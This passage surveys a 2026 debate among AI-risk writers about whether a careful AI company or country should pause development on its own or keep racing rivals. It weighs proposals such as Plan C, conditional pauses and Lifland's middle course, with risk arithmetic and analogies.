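The calculation also makes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe acceptable whenever the alternative is riskier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the concern that officials could reason this way and come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Someone who rejects premise 3, that conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse, may think nobody is entitled to impose such a risk on the public, whatever their rivals do.

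### The dispute over stopping alone

In late 2026 several writers who agree that AI might kill everyone argued about whether a careful company should stop if its rivals won't. The essayist Scott Alexander began the dispute on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026), which criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". The position, as he describes it, is that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their employees should resign even if they work on safety, and countries should restrict AI even if others won't.

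Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. His earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, made fun of opponents who interpret every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal for America to stop alone. But he thinks careful companies also need a plan in case no global pause happens.

Under this backup, Plan C, the careful companies stay ahead until AI is nearly superintelligent. They then pause together for as long as their lead allows and use their advanced models to study alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They release the result just before the careless companies catch up. Alexander admits this is dangerous. His best argument is that if a race can't be stopped, the leader's few spare months may be all the time anyone has to make AI safe, and a careful company that has left the race can't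 use them.

Plan C assumes that careless rivals are close enough to build superintelligence themselves, and that the careful companies would stop when they were nearly there. Stopping late makes some sense, since researchers might learn more from models that are nearly superintelligent. In Gan's illustration, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. If that is roughly right, a month of delay near the end would help more than a month now. But Gan assumed that figure, and a company that had worked for years to stay ahead would be most tempted to continue near the end.

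The plan also assumes that a few months would be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, an agreement with China is worth much more than a slightly longer lead.

The economics writer Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead and some market power before they can afford expensive precautions. If the leaders paused, the followers would catch up and companies would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so in his view a pause now would give up the lead before it was needed. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says this did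 not influence his views.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should ordinarily stop, and need a very good reason to continue. He accepts that the world might fail to agree on a pause and then need a backup, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that stopping and preparing a backup usually conflict. Extreme demands to stop might damage the backup, he says, but more reasonable ones would probably help it. He also thinks people who resign and explain why have clearly made the public more aware of the danger.

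His argument assumes that rivals or their governments will respond somewhat to what a careful company does, but it doesn't require rivals to stop. If nobody responded, he would have to rely on the claim that building such a thing is wrong in itself, which he finds plausible although he doesn't consider himself a deontologist.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research on making models more capable, move the employees doing that research to alignment and its existing products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and change the definition as others joined.

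A company needs much less optimism about its rivals to justify a temporary pause than a permanent one. With the figures above, stopping for good is safer only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the race ends. Suppose instead that a company pauses for three months and resumes if nobody follows, by which time it has lost enough of its lead to raise the risk from 20 to 21 per cent. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of ending the race, because a 95 per cent chance of facing a 21 per cent risk gives an overall risk of about 20 per cent. A pause that raised the risk further would need a better chance of ending the race, but a company can limit the increase by deciding in advance how long to wait.

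Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. A company that promises to stop if others do must later judge whether they have, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses first doesn't have to make this kind of judgment until the end of the pause, when it will be tempted to conclude too quickly that nobody has followed. It should therefore say beforehand what it would count as following.

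In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on broader grounds. He argues that it is in practice the same as openly trying to win the race for America. Under both plans, people who believe they are the good side build dangerous AI as fast as possible so that they will have time to do good with it. Buterin asks what happens if the other side is just as sincere. He borrows Alexander's earlier distinction between weapons that work better for whoever is right and weapons that work equally well for anyone, and places racing in the second group.

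Buterin is right that a rule that the more careful side should race will in practice lead almost everyone to race, because few developers think they are the careless side. But some developers may still be more careful than others, and an outsider who could compare their precautions might reasonably prefer one to win. The objection is stronger against a company that judges its own precautions, and it gives such a company a good reason to let outsiders make the comparison.

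Alexander replied with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one country should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. In each case he would first try hard for an agreement, but if that failed, he would not ask the better side to give up.

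In one of Ben Pace's analogies, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens' army or arrest it too. In another analogy, an employee's company works on safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. The company then decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

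The two sets of analogies differ in whether joining the contest adds to the danger. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians from Russia's, and a country's nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a second doomsday device protects nobody from the first. An AI company resembles Ukraine if its models can defend people against a rival's, or if it can keep the rival from finishing. It resembles Pace's company if its main effect is to add another AI that might escape control. Some companies may fit both descriptions, and then neither set of analogies settles the matter.

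Pace's Mexican example also includes a government that can stop both armies, which makes it a better guide to how the public should treat a careful AI company than to what the company should do while nobody can stop its rivals. His employee example has no such government, so it is a more direct answer to Alexander.

For countries, Lifland recommends something between stopping for good and Plan C. Under this plan, America would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on how China would react to the pause, and nobody can be confident about that. But the damage from a failed attempt would be limited if America noticed soon enough that China was catching up.

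The disagreement is partly about which mistake would be worse. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little, and that people would be unlikely to leave such a useful technology unused for very long. This is a good reply to those who fear a permanent global pause, but a weaker one to Alexander, who fears that a careful company would stop while others continued to develop dangerous AI.

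Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. He described the delay as a way of holding the company to a higher standard, and did not make it conditional on what rivals did. The delay is much shorter than the pause Irving's opponents fear, but it shows that a leading company can slow down somewhat without waiting for the others.
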